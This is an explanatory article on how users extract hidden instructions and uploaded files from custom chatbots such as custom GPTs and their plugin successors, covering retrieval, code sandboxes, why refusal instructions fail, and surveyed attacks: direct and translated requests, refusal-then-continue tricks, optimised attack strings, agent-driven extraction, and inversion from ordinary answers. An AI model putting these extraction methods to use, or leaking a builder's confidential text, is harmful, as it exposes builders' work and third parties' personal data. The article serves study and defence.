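# Extracting confidential files and instructions from custom chatbots: how refusals work, where they leak, and what defences guarantee

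## What does a custom chatbot hold, and who might want to take it out?

A custom chatbot is a general language model that someone has set up with private instructions, files and tools and then offered to other people. A language model is a program that continues a text one word or word-piece at a time. The same model can serve as a bookkeeping tutor or a software firm's help desk, depending on the instructions, files and tools added to it. The best-known example is the custom GPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2023 as an addition to ChatGPT. Builders make one without programming, by describing the chatbot in ordinary language and uploading documents.

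The builder configures the chatbot, the platform (OpenAI, for a custom GPT) hosts it, and the user talks to it. Builders often want users to benefit from the added material without being able to take it. An extraction attack is an attempt to recover the instructions, or all or part of the files, from a chatbot already in service. The problem appeared soon after custom GPTs launched. When OpenAI postponed the opening of its GPT Store, a catalogue of custom GPTs, BGR was already reporting on research that found custom GPTs did not protect their builders' prompts. Many builders add a refusal instruction, a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions and files private. How much that sentence can protect depends partly on where the material is when the user asks a question.

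### One question, step by step

Suppose a training company sells a bookkeeping course and gives paying learners a custom chatbot. The company has uploaded four files: the course book, a tutors' guide with model answers, an internal sheet of prices and discounts, and feedback from past learners, some of whom are named. OpenAI allows builders to upload much more than this. Its help page *Creating and editing GPTs* gives a limit of 20 files of up to 512 MB each, or about 10 GB in all.

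The same page distinguishes instructions, which set how the chatbot should behave in every conversation, from knowledge files, which supply reference material. The instructions go into the system prompt, the text that the platform places before the conversation and normally hides from the user. The training company's system prompt tells the model to act as a patient tutor, to explain a method before giving a solution, and not to reveal its instructions or files.

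Files need more preparation because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Four long documents would fill much of that window or overflow it, and most of their content would be irrelevant to the question. So the platform cuts the files into short passages. The example has 400 passages of about 300 words each: 240 from the course book, 90 from the tutors' guide, 20 from the price sheet and 50 from the feedback.

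A second, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on the same subject get similar lists even where they share few words. The usual way to compare two embeddings is to treat them as arrows in space and take the cosine of the angle between them. For a question q and a passage p:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the arrows point the same way. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

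All of this happens once, after the upload. When a learner later asks how to record a deposit that the business may have to pay back, the platform loads the system prompt and computes an embedding for the question. It compares this embedding with the 400 stored ones and picks the five passages with the highest scores. It puts these passages into the context window with the question and the conversation so far, and the model writes its answer from everything in the window. This procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some products put a short document into the window whole, and many let the model word the search query itself.

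The five passages, out of 400, total roughly 1,500 words. The learner may see an answer of only 150 words, so the context window holds much more private text than the learner sees. Some of that text may not belong there. For example, three passages might come from the course book, one from the tutors' guide, with the model answer to this exercise, and one from the feedback file, where a named learner describes getting deposits wrong. The formula ranks passages by similarity of meaning, regardless of who is allowed to read them. A builder or platform that wants to restrict access has to add that rule separately.

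Word-for-word repetition of a passage may be intended. OpenAI advises builders who want quotations from uploaded files to ask for them in the instructions. The step that lets a tutoring chatbot quote a definition from the course book also lets it quote the model answers, and only the builder's instructions distinguish the two cases.

### Whole files in a code sandbox

Search by meaning suits questions that a paragraph can answer, but not questions about the whole price sheet. The average discount across all customers, for example, depends on every row, and five passages contain only some of them. Platforms therefore offer a second way to use the files. In a custom GPT, the builder turns on an option called Code Interpreter & Data Analysis, which OpenAI describes as a way to run calculations, analyse data and generate charts.

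With the option on, the platform gives the chatbot a code sandbox, a closed environment where it can run programs and open files. The sandbox contains the complete uploaded files. The model writes a short program, the sandbox runs it, the output goes into the context window, and the model uses it to answer. To calculate the average discount, the program reads the entire sheet and returns one number.

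The sandbox keeps programs away from the platform's other systems and other customers' data. However, any program the model writes inside it can read the builder's files, and the limit of five passages no longer applies. A complete file also contains things that rarely survive being cut into passages, such as page layout, hidden spreadsheet columns, comments and the name of the person who last saved it. Some builders will have a sandbox without having considered this, because OpenAI accepts certain file types only when the option is on.

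Newer products widen this path. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes cloud-based assistants that teams share. Each has a workspace for files, code, tools and memory, and continues a job over many steps. Such an agent normally works on whole files.

### What there is to lose

A leak can therefore expose the system prompt, the retrieved passages or the original files. These are held in different places, so a measure that protects one may not protect the others.

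| At risk | In the training company's chatbot | When the model can reach it | What a leak gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tutoring method, house rules, refusal instruction | In every conversation, from the start | The design of the chatbot |
| Retrieved passages | Up to five of the 400 per question | When a question resembles them | Fragments, including any that ranked high by accident |
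| Original files | Four complete documents | While the code sandbox holds them | Everything, in its original form |

If the company switches off the code sandbox, it removes the most direct way to get the four documents, but the system prompt and the passages remain as exposed as before. Shortening the system prompt to two harmless lines does nothing to protect the files.

Builders also want secrecy for different reasons, and those reasons determine what counts as a leak. The company sells the course book, so a usable copy of the whole text replaces a purchase. A paraphrase of one chapter does little harm, since explaining the chapter is the tutor's job. Paraphrasing the price sheet does leak it, because a customer who learns that a competitor gets 30 per cent off has the secret, whatever the wording. OpenAI lists handbooks and internal content among the material that suits knowledge files,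 so uploading internal documents like the price sheet is an accepted use of the product.

The feedback file holds personal data. Leaking even one retrieved passage with a name in it can harm someone who neither built nor uses the chatbot and probably does not know it exists.

The last reason is that the product's design makes it easy to copy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) compared the new custom GPTs with the add-ons they replaced, which developers had written in code and run outside ChatGPT. A custom GPT was more like a chatbot with specific knowledge and instructions. That made it easy to build, but it also means that someone who obtains the instructions and files has nearly everything needed to offer the same product under another name. A system prompt that asks for a friendly tone and short answers is of almost no use to a rival, but one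 that encodes years of experience in teaching bookkeeping may be most of what makes the product useful.

### Who is after it

The most likely attacker is an ordinary learner with a valid login who can only type messages and read replies. Text that makes a model depart from its instructions is called a prompt injection, or a direct prompt injection if the user types it.

Several features of custom GPTs help this user. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, every conversation starts without saved memory or earlier chats, so past refusals don't affect a new attempt. Builders cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs, so the training company would not see the attempts in ChatGPT, whether or not they succeeded. The company may also have tested its refusals on a different model from the one this user is talking to. Users can switch models where others are available to them, and when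 OpenAI retires a model, it moves the GPTs that used it to a similar one.

Some people can read a custom chatbot's configuration without attacking it. For OpenAI's company and university workspaces, *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes separate permissions to chat with a GPT, view its settings and edit it. A colleague with permission to view the settings can open the configuration. A refusal instruction is aimed only at people who can chat with the GPT but not view or edit its settings.

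A different adversary writes a document that the chatbot will later read. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the malicious text arrives in a web page, an e-mail or an uploaded file, and the user who triggers it may be innocent. The training company is exposed without having noticed, because outsiders wrote its feedback file. If a past learner's comment contains text addressed to the model, that text enters the context window whenever a question retrieves the passage. The learner does not see the answer, so to profit from the attack they also need a way to get the data out, such as a connected service to which the chatbot can send a request. Custom GPTs can have such connections. OpenAI warns that parts of a user's input may go to the outside service, though ChatGPT may ask the user for approval first, depending on the set-up. OpenAI claims that workspace agents have built-in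 safeguards that help them keep to their instructions when they meet misleading outside content, including prompt injection, but its announcement gives no failure rate.

The remaining adversary can see the traffic or the servers, and so never has to get anything past the model. This could be an employee of the platform, an intruder with a stolen administrator account, or the operator of a connected service. Encryption hides the text of a message in transit but not its length or timing, and it doesn't stop someone who is authorized to read the stored copy. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, conversations with GPTs are available through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. For workspace agents, administrators can see each agent's configuration and runs through a similar interface. Where a chatbot calls outside services, OpenAI neither audits nor controls how those services store or use what they receive.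 Most of this access is legitimate and some of it is useful, since an administrator who can read conversations can notice an extraction attack that the builder cannot. Instructions in the system prompt don't affect any of this access, which can be limited only by decisions about where the data is stored and who holds the keys.

### From custom GPTs to plugins

Custom GPTs, on which researchers did much of the early work, are about to disappear, and the plugins replacing them change the question of secrecy. OpenAI has used the word "plugin" for two different things. The first ChatGPT plugins, released in March 2023, were programs that developers ran outside ChatGPT. OpenAI removed them from the ChatGPT home screen on 6 November 2023, the day of its developer conference, and Gizmodo reported that in December it wrote to their developers asking them to turn their work into GPTs. The new plugins,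 which are replacing custom GPTs three years later, are packages of instructions, reference files and connections to other services that a user adds to ordinary ChatGPT.

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI introduced workspace agents as "an evolution of GPTs" for its business and education plans, and said GPTs would remain available while teams tried the agents out. By the autumn it had decided to retire custom GPTs on all plans. Holders of personal accounts, free or paid, can no longer create or publish them, and creation ended for the affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has scheduled the retirement for 11 December 2026, or 11 February 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the United States government's security programme for cloud services. The Peruvian news site enlinea.pe, reporting OpenAI's notice to users in mid-November, still gave 11 December.

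Until then, existing GPTs keep working, and builders can convert them into plugins if OpenAI has enabled migration for their account. The original GPT then becomes read-only. According to a September 2026 report in the Italian financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore, the GPT's instructions become a "skill", a written procedure that ChatGPT loads when a task calls for it, and custom connections to outside services will often need rebuilding. Uploaded files can also be carried over, but users' access is not, so the builder has to share the plugin with them again.

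OpenAI told builders in a notice that they could download the replacement plugin as a ZIP file and share it directly, according to enlinea.pe and the Peruvian business newspaper Gestión. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* confirms that a person with the right permission can upload a plugin ZIP to ChatGPT on the web. By contrast, Cal Poly, a Californian university, told its users that custom GPTs had no export function and that anyone changing accounts would have to rebuild them by hand.

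OpenAI's *Package your plugin* describes such a package as containing a small manifest that names the plugin and a folder for each skill. Each folder has a file called SKILL.md, which holds the skill's instructions as readable text. According to OpenAI's guidance for developers moving plugins from Anthropic's Claude, scripts and reference files go in the same folder. When the desktop app installs a plugin from a local catalogue, it keeps a copy on the user's computer.

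If the training company converts its tutor and sends the ZIP to its learners, every learner will have the tutoring method and any of the four documents that went into the package. This is an inference from the file format, and OpenAI does not present it as a warning. Learners could read the instructions, including the one telling the tutor to refuse, in any text editor without having to trick a model. OpenAI's permissions limit who may install a plugin, and uploading is off by default in Enterprise workspaces, but neither control stops someone from reading a file they have already received.

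Other channels expose less, or at least less obviously. A plugin published inside a workspace stays with that workspace's members. If a builder submits a plugin to the public directory, the ZIP goes to OpenAI for review. People browsing the directory can look through a plugin's skills before installing it, but it is less certain how much of the underlying text they can read. The packaging format also lets a builder keep the material more firmly separate, by including the address of a remote server in its place. The manifest declares the settings for that connection without the secret credentials. The course book then stays on the company's machine and the company decides what each request returns, so the protection depends on the company's permission rules.

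Extraction remains a problem for any chatbot that keeps the builder's text on a server and shows users only the replies. This includes assistants that developers build on OpenAI's models for their own websites, which are separate from custom GPTs. It also includes Google's Gems and the agents that customers build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which likewise combine a general model with private instructions and reference material. Anthropic's Skills are closer to the new plugins, since a Skill can bundle procedures, examples, reference files and scripts for Claude to use.

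## How does an instruction to refuse work, and why does it sometimes fail?

The bookkeeping tutor's refusal instruction is text in the context window, alongside the retrieved passages and the learner's message. It makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it does not remove the private text.

At each step the model gives every possible next word-piece a score s, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

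P(i) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Suppose a learner asks for the tutors' guide and the tutor has only two possible openings, one refusing and one complying. If the refusal instruction puts the refusal 4.6 points ahead, the odds are e^4.6 to 1, or about 100 to 1, and the tutor refuses about 99 times in 100. Rewording the request may cut the lead to 2.2 points. The odds then fall to about 9 to 1, and the tutor begins to comply about one time in ten. These scores are invented, but the formula is the usual one, and it never gives any opening a probability of exactly zero.

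A file permission works differently. A program checks who is asking, looks up whether that person may open the file, and returns either the file or an error. The wording of the request does not affect the result. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested custom GPTs and found a permission of this kind. A builder could download the uploaded files from the code sandbox, while a user who followed the same link got a "File not found" error. The permission did not cover copies of the files, but that is a mistake in a rule, and a programmer who finds it can fix it for every user and every wording at once. Nobody can do that for a sentence in a system prompt, because its effect depends on all the text around it.

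### Where the refusal gives way

A builder who uploads a file wants the chatbot to use it. To tell a learner which line of an entry is wrong, the tutor has to consult the model answer and then write about that line without giving away the rest. Traces of a secret can slip into such writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write freely. All seven main models left detectable traces of the word. A stronger instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, mostly pushed the writing towards the word's opposite. For example, a model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

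A model can refuse every direct request for a secret and still reveal traces of it in other answers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight recent models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, yet the researchers' decoding programs could still detect signs of it in some models' ordinary answers. Such faint traces could not be used to reconstruct a course book, but they might reveal a single number, such as a discount from the price sheet. Reasoning models can also leak secrets in the intermediate steps they write before answering. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) reports that these models used private data freely in those steps despite instructions to be discreet, and that 9.4 per cent of the leaks in final answers came from reasoning that spilled over.

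Training creates two more weaknesses. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 ways round a refusal on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests, and traced the failures to these weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a request that brings these aims into conflict. When asked to open its answer with a particular enthusiastic phrase, GPT-4 complied with 22 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 6 per cent when a plain greeting replaced the phrase.

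Their other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from a much wider range of text than the examples that train it to refuse, so it can interpret requests in forms its refusal training didn't cover. When Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3 per cent, mostly because it could not interpret them. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, a type its developer had apparently trained it against. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude.

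Developers replaced those models long ago, but later papers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by classifying the kinds of text used in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques, including some that a model can resist when they are used alone.

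The first cause seems to be a bigger problem for a custom chatbot than it was in these tests. Developers had trained GPT-4 and Claude to refuse harmful requests, but quoting a bookkeeping course is harmless and usually helpful. The tutor therefore refuses largely because the model tends to follow instructions, and the same tendency inclines it to do what the learner asks. Developers now train models to give the builder's text priority, which helps but doesn't guarantee a refusal.

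The refusal also depends mostly on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful requests to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers forced the version of Llama-2 without safety training to start with an apology and the words "but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Safety training can therefore look successful while changing little beyond the opening. When the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

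This helps explain why the same request can fail several times and then succeed. A chatbot usually picks its words at random, according to their probabilities, and if an answer happens to begin by complying instead of refusing, the rest can continue the same way.

Two later papers qualify the finding. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th word-pieces, so shallow refusal results from how developers train models, and they can deepen it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still registers harm far into a harmful answer, even though the model keeps writing it. Researchers could detect this clearly when they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and examined the internal state at that point.

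Other researchers have looked for the refusal inside the model. While a model works, it represents each word-piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

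The result is a direction in the space of activations. Scaling it to length 1 gives r̂, and replacing each activation x with x − r̂(r̂ · x) removes the part of x that lies along that direction. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information might be dangerous.

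A learner who can only type messages cannot edit activations. But Arditi and colleagues found, in a preliminary analysis, that adding certain strings to the end of a request suppresses the same direction, so typed text can partly reproduce the edit's effect. In their tests, the effect of a system prompt varied widely between models. With the direction removed from Llama-2 7B, attacks succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time without the model's standard system prompt and 22.6 per cent with it. On Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

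Later findings have weakened the claim that there is just one refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still extracts such a direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a model's representation of harm from its representation of refusal. This separation probably matters for custom chatbots because a request for a price sheet gives the model no harm to detect, so the refusal instruction may have to trigger the refusal by itself.

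The experiments of Wei, Qi and Arditi all concern harmful requests. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied instructions to keep a system prompt secret. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 refusal instructions and 200 attacks on each of three small open models, and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word-piece when it writes the next one. Their measure was the refusal instruction's share:

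share = A_instruction / (A_instruction + A_attack)

Each A is the average attention on that piece of text. In successful attacks the share was typically low from the first word of the answer, and in failed attacks it was higher. Yang and colleagues call the shift "attention drift". It starts because the attacker asks for something that the model is about to write, so the attack's words match the model's next step slightly better than the refusal instruction does. The exponential in softmax then magnifies the difference.

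This fits what Qi and colleagues found about first words, but it is an association observed in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also built a defence that pulls attention back to the refusal instruction, and it reduced leaks. But they also trained it to produce refusals, so the change in attention may not be the only cause.

### Three refusal instructions under test

The most direct experiment on refusal instructions in custom GPTs is very small. Shen and colleagues had found six GPTs, among 296 live ones with the code sandbox switched on, that withheld their files because the builder had told them to. They took three refusal instructions from this group and built 12 new GPTs. Nine combined each refusal instruction with each of three ordinary system prompts from a public collection, and the other three had only a refusal instruction. Every GPT held the same four files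 of stories written by GPT-4o, which the researchers then tried to download.

| System prompt | Instruction 1: long set of rules | Instruction 2: stock reply to questions about files or design | Instruction 3: three short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 100% leaked | 0% | 25% |
| Prompt 2 (web developer) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt 3 (Socratic questioner) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

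The first instruction protected every file when used alone, but none when combined with a system prompt. The second protected files only when combined with the first system prompt. Each of these two instructions failed to protect 12 of 16 files, while the third failed to protect one.

Shen and colleagues credit the third instruction's success to its clear ban on downloads. That explanation is doubtful, because the first instruction also forbids making files "available for download", and at greater length. The third instruction also tells the GPT to answer only questions about Magento, a program for running online shops, which would rule out a request for a story file even without the ban on downloads. Web development and Socratic questioning are off the subject too, so a GPT that obeyed this restriction strictly would be useless for the job in its system prompt. The experiment measured leaks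 but did not test whether the GPT was still useful.

Each GPT had only four files, so a result could change only in steps of 25 percentage points. A GPT that leaked each file half the time, independently, would still protect all four in one trial in 16. The files were also not four separate tests, since one refusal can cover them all. Even so, a swing from 0 to 100 per cent when only the neighbouring text changes is hard to attribute to chance. A builder who copies a refusal instruction from someone else's chatbot therefore cannot count on the same result.

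Yang and colleagues attacked far more applications, but without this control. Of the 1,200 live applications they attacked on six platforms, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, and about 52 per cent of the leaked prompts contained a refusal instruction. Hundreds of such instructions therefore failed, but we can't tell how much the instructions helped without knowing what share of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one.

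### Contests to keep a secret

Several contests have hidden a short secret in a system prompt and invited many people to extract it. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), players of an online game wrote instructions to guard an access code, and other players tried to get past them. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many of the attacks also worked on other models, and some of the strategies worked on real applications. In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, the player tries to extract a password. According to *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), the attacker sends one message and must guess the password from the single reply. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes the levels of a version built for research. At the lowest level, the model gives the password to anyone who asks. The next level adds an instruction not to reveal it, which is the weakest defence in the game, and higher levels add programs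 that check the messages and answers.

The most complete data come from a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security, which Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams tried to stop a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B from revealing a six-character secret. They could write a system prompt and add two filters, one an ordinary program and one a language model. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences after checking that the chatbots still answered normal questions. Attackers then held 137,063 conversations with the accepted chatbots and broke every defence at least once.

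Only 5,461 of those conversations succeeded, or 4 per cent, but attacking teams won 610 of the 1,186 pairings of team and defence, just over half. Longer conversations succeeded more often. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15 per cent of the successful conversations and about 6 per cent of the others. One of the three prize-winning teams asked for answers that began with a refusal and then continued, which shows that opening with a refusal does not guarantee that the rest of the answer will refuse. Because the defences included filters, the contest gives no separate failure rate for refusal instructions, but it does show that instructions and filters together failed against determined people.

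Both models in that contest are now obsolete. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, repeated the exercise on 363 models available in October 2026. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a researcher attacked the models. It got the code from 296 and failed with 50, and the other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. Although the order expressly forbade revealing the code through translation, a request for a French translation was the first attack to succeed on 116 models. The agent tried French first, so this result doesn't show whether French works better than other languages.

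Most of the newest models from the large American laboratories kept the code secret, including GPT-5.5 and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 leaked it, as did prominent open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The improvement was uneven, since the original GPT-5 kept the code secret but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that passing shows only that a model resisted the attacks they tried. The test was also easier than the tutor's job in one respect, because no conversation required the model to use the code, whereas the tutor must use its model answers constantly.

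### What repetition adds

A low success rate per attempt protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. After 300 attempts the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If a stronger refusal cuts p to 0.1 per cent, the chance after 300 attempts is 26 per cent, and the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95 per cent. When Shen and colleagues ran their tests, a paid ChatGPT account allowed 40 messages every three hours, so one person could send 300 in less than a day.

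The formula fails when attempts are not independent. If a chatbot always picks the most likely next word, the same message will normally get the same answer, so asking 300 times is little better than asking once. The formula also fails when some chatbots leak much more easily than others. If one chatbot in 100 always leaks and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 per cent, but 300 attempts on one chatbot chosen at random still have only a 1 per cent chance of success.

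The contests show that assuming attempts are independent can greatly overestimate how often attacks succeed. At SaTML, each pairing of team and defence had about 116 conversations on average. If each conversation had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, about 99 per cent of pairings with that many conversations would have been broken, but only 51 per cent were. Some of the gap arises because teams spread their efforts unevenly, and some because certain defences were much harder than others. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues ran their agent through about 2,700 further conversations with the models that had held out and got one new code. Independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success would have yielded about 27.

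Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. People learn from refusals, change their approach and share what works, so the 200th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Builders rarely test for this kind of persistence. Even if attempts were independent, a tutor that leaks on 1 per cent of them would show no leaks in 37 per cent of 100-attempt trials.

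## How can a user recover the hidden instructions?

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published one of the first studies of this problem, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they attacked an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 and distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model do a different job from the one its developer set. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print some or all of the developer's instructions.

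Within months, users posted what they took to be the instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. In April, Fortune (2023) reported that David An, a mathematics student and software developer, had got Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to reveal the instructions Snap had written for it. Those instructions showed that the chatbot had access to the user's city. Outsiders could rarely check whether leaked instructions were accurate, because only the companies had the originals.

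### Asking for the text

The system prompt is in the context window, so the simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat the text it was given. If the model refuses, the attacker can disguise the request as another task, such as writing a summary or comparing two assistants.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how well users can extract hidden prompts by asking for them. They wrote five short requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and tried them on 11 models whose prompts they knew. They recovered at least 90 per cent of the text for 86 per cent of the prompts on GPT-4, and for 68 per cent on Alpaca-7B, the model that leaked least. An attack on one GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar. GPT-4 and several other models had built-in markers separating the system prompt from the user's message, but these did not stop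 the leaks. The test prompts contained no refusal instruction, so the figures describe undefended chatbots. Developers have since replaced all these models.

Direct requests still worked on one leading product in January 2026. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its system prompt, claiming to need it for a comparison. Claude Code printed the whole prompt, which was 6,973 tokens (word-pieces) long. Its subagents, helper models that it gives parts of a job, refused at first. The researchers then told Claude Code to try extraction techniques on them, and it obtained their instructions too.

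Attackers can also ask for the text in another form, such as a translation, a code or a different layout. This exploits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, and it can defeat an output filter that looks for the original wording. Bing Chat was instructed to refuse to discuss its prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito failed to get the text in English, but they got it in Japanese and translated it back. In October 2026, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that translation still worked on many models.

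### Letting a program find the request

Writing requests by hand is slow, and one that works on one chatbot may fail on the next. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, had a program search for them instead. The attacker cannot see inside the target chatbot, so the search runs on a stand-in: an open model and a collection of practice system prompts. The program looks for an attack text a that makes the stand-in repeat each practice prompt e, by minimising this quantity:

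loss(a) = −Σ_e (1/n_e) Σ_i log P(e_i | e, a, e_1 … e_(i−1))

Here n_e is the number of word-pieces in the practice prompt, and P is the probability that the model writes the next piece of that prompt correctly, given the prompt, the attack text and the pieces it has already repeated. A lower loss means a more faithful copy. The program estimates how swapping one word-piece of the attack text for another would change the loss, tries the most promising swaps, and stops when the loss no longer falls.

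Long prompts make this search difficult. If the model gets each piece right with probability 0.9, it reproduces a 100-piece prompt perfectly about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Hui and colleagues therefore started by trying to recover only the first few pieces of each practice prompt, then added more in stages. They then sent several finished attack texts to the target and kept what the answers had in common.

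They tried this on 50 live applications on Poe, a platform that hosts custom chatbots, and recovered the exact system prompt from 68 per cent of them. Handwritten requests from earlier papers worked on 20 per cent.

AI agents have since made such searches more flexible. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half longer conversations, and let it choose among them according to a standard formula:

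score = average success + √2 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used the technique being scored. Suppose the agent has made 12 attempts, ten with a technique that averages 0.5 and two with one that has always failed. The formula gives the first technique about 1.2 and the second about 1.6, so the agent tries the second again. This stops the agent from settling too early on a technique that started well.

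The agent's advantage over older methods is modest and depends on the target. With three attempts against a known prompt on GPT-4o, the best text it recovered had a similarity of 0.727 to the original, compared with 0.701 for a catalogue of handwritten attacks. On DeepSeek V3, the catalogue scored higher, at 0.950 to the agent's 0.752. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.801 and the full agent 0.756 after three attempts. After ten attempts, the agent had reached 0.889, while plain requests had not improved.

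### Working backwards from ordinary answers

An attacker can also use a method called inversion to infer the instructions without seeing them. The method first relied on the probabilities that a model computes for its next word. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. The effect on the most likely next words could fade later in the passage, but the probabilities of the many unlikely words still showed traces of the change.

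Morris and colleagues then trained a second model, an inverter, on pairs of prompts and probability lists. The inverter reconstructed 27 per cent of the test prompts exactly from the 32,000 probabilities that Llama-2 7B produced for a single word. The test prompts were short, at most 64 word-pieces.

Some parts of a prompt affect only later words of the answer. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) therefore fed their inverter the probabilities from several successive words. For programming prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, this raised the share recovered exactly from 17 to 60 per cent. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the share reached only about 22 per cent.

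A learner using the bookkeeping tutor sees its words but not their probabilities, so these methods mainly apply to models that developers offer through programming interfaces. Even with those models, an attacker may need thousands of requests to work out the probabilities for one word.

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) removed this obstacle by using only written answers. They asked each test chatbot to describe itself, suggest questions, list uses and compare itself with ChatGPT. These four harmless requests produced 64 short answers. An inverter trained on 25,000 invented system prompts and their answers then generated a guess at the instructions. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

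The approach works because instructions shape every answer. If the tutor explains a method before the solution in 20 out of 20 answers, an observer can guess the rule even if no answer quotes it.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tried to reconstruct 29 real GPT Store prompts, which they ran on GPT-3.5. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals, scoring 6.4 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. But GPT-4o rated 19 of the 29 as likely to produce similar answers to the originals. The figure was 99 per cent for invented prompts like those in the training data, which makes it a poor guide to real chatbots. GPT-4o also rated the prompts without running them, and the researchers call its ratings noisy.

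Inversion is harder to stop than a direct request because the attacker never asks for the prompt, but infers it from the same answers that make the chatbot useful. An instruction to refuse requests for the prompt therefore doesn't apply, and a filter for suspicious messages is little help because the attacker's messages look like those of any new user.

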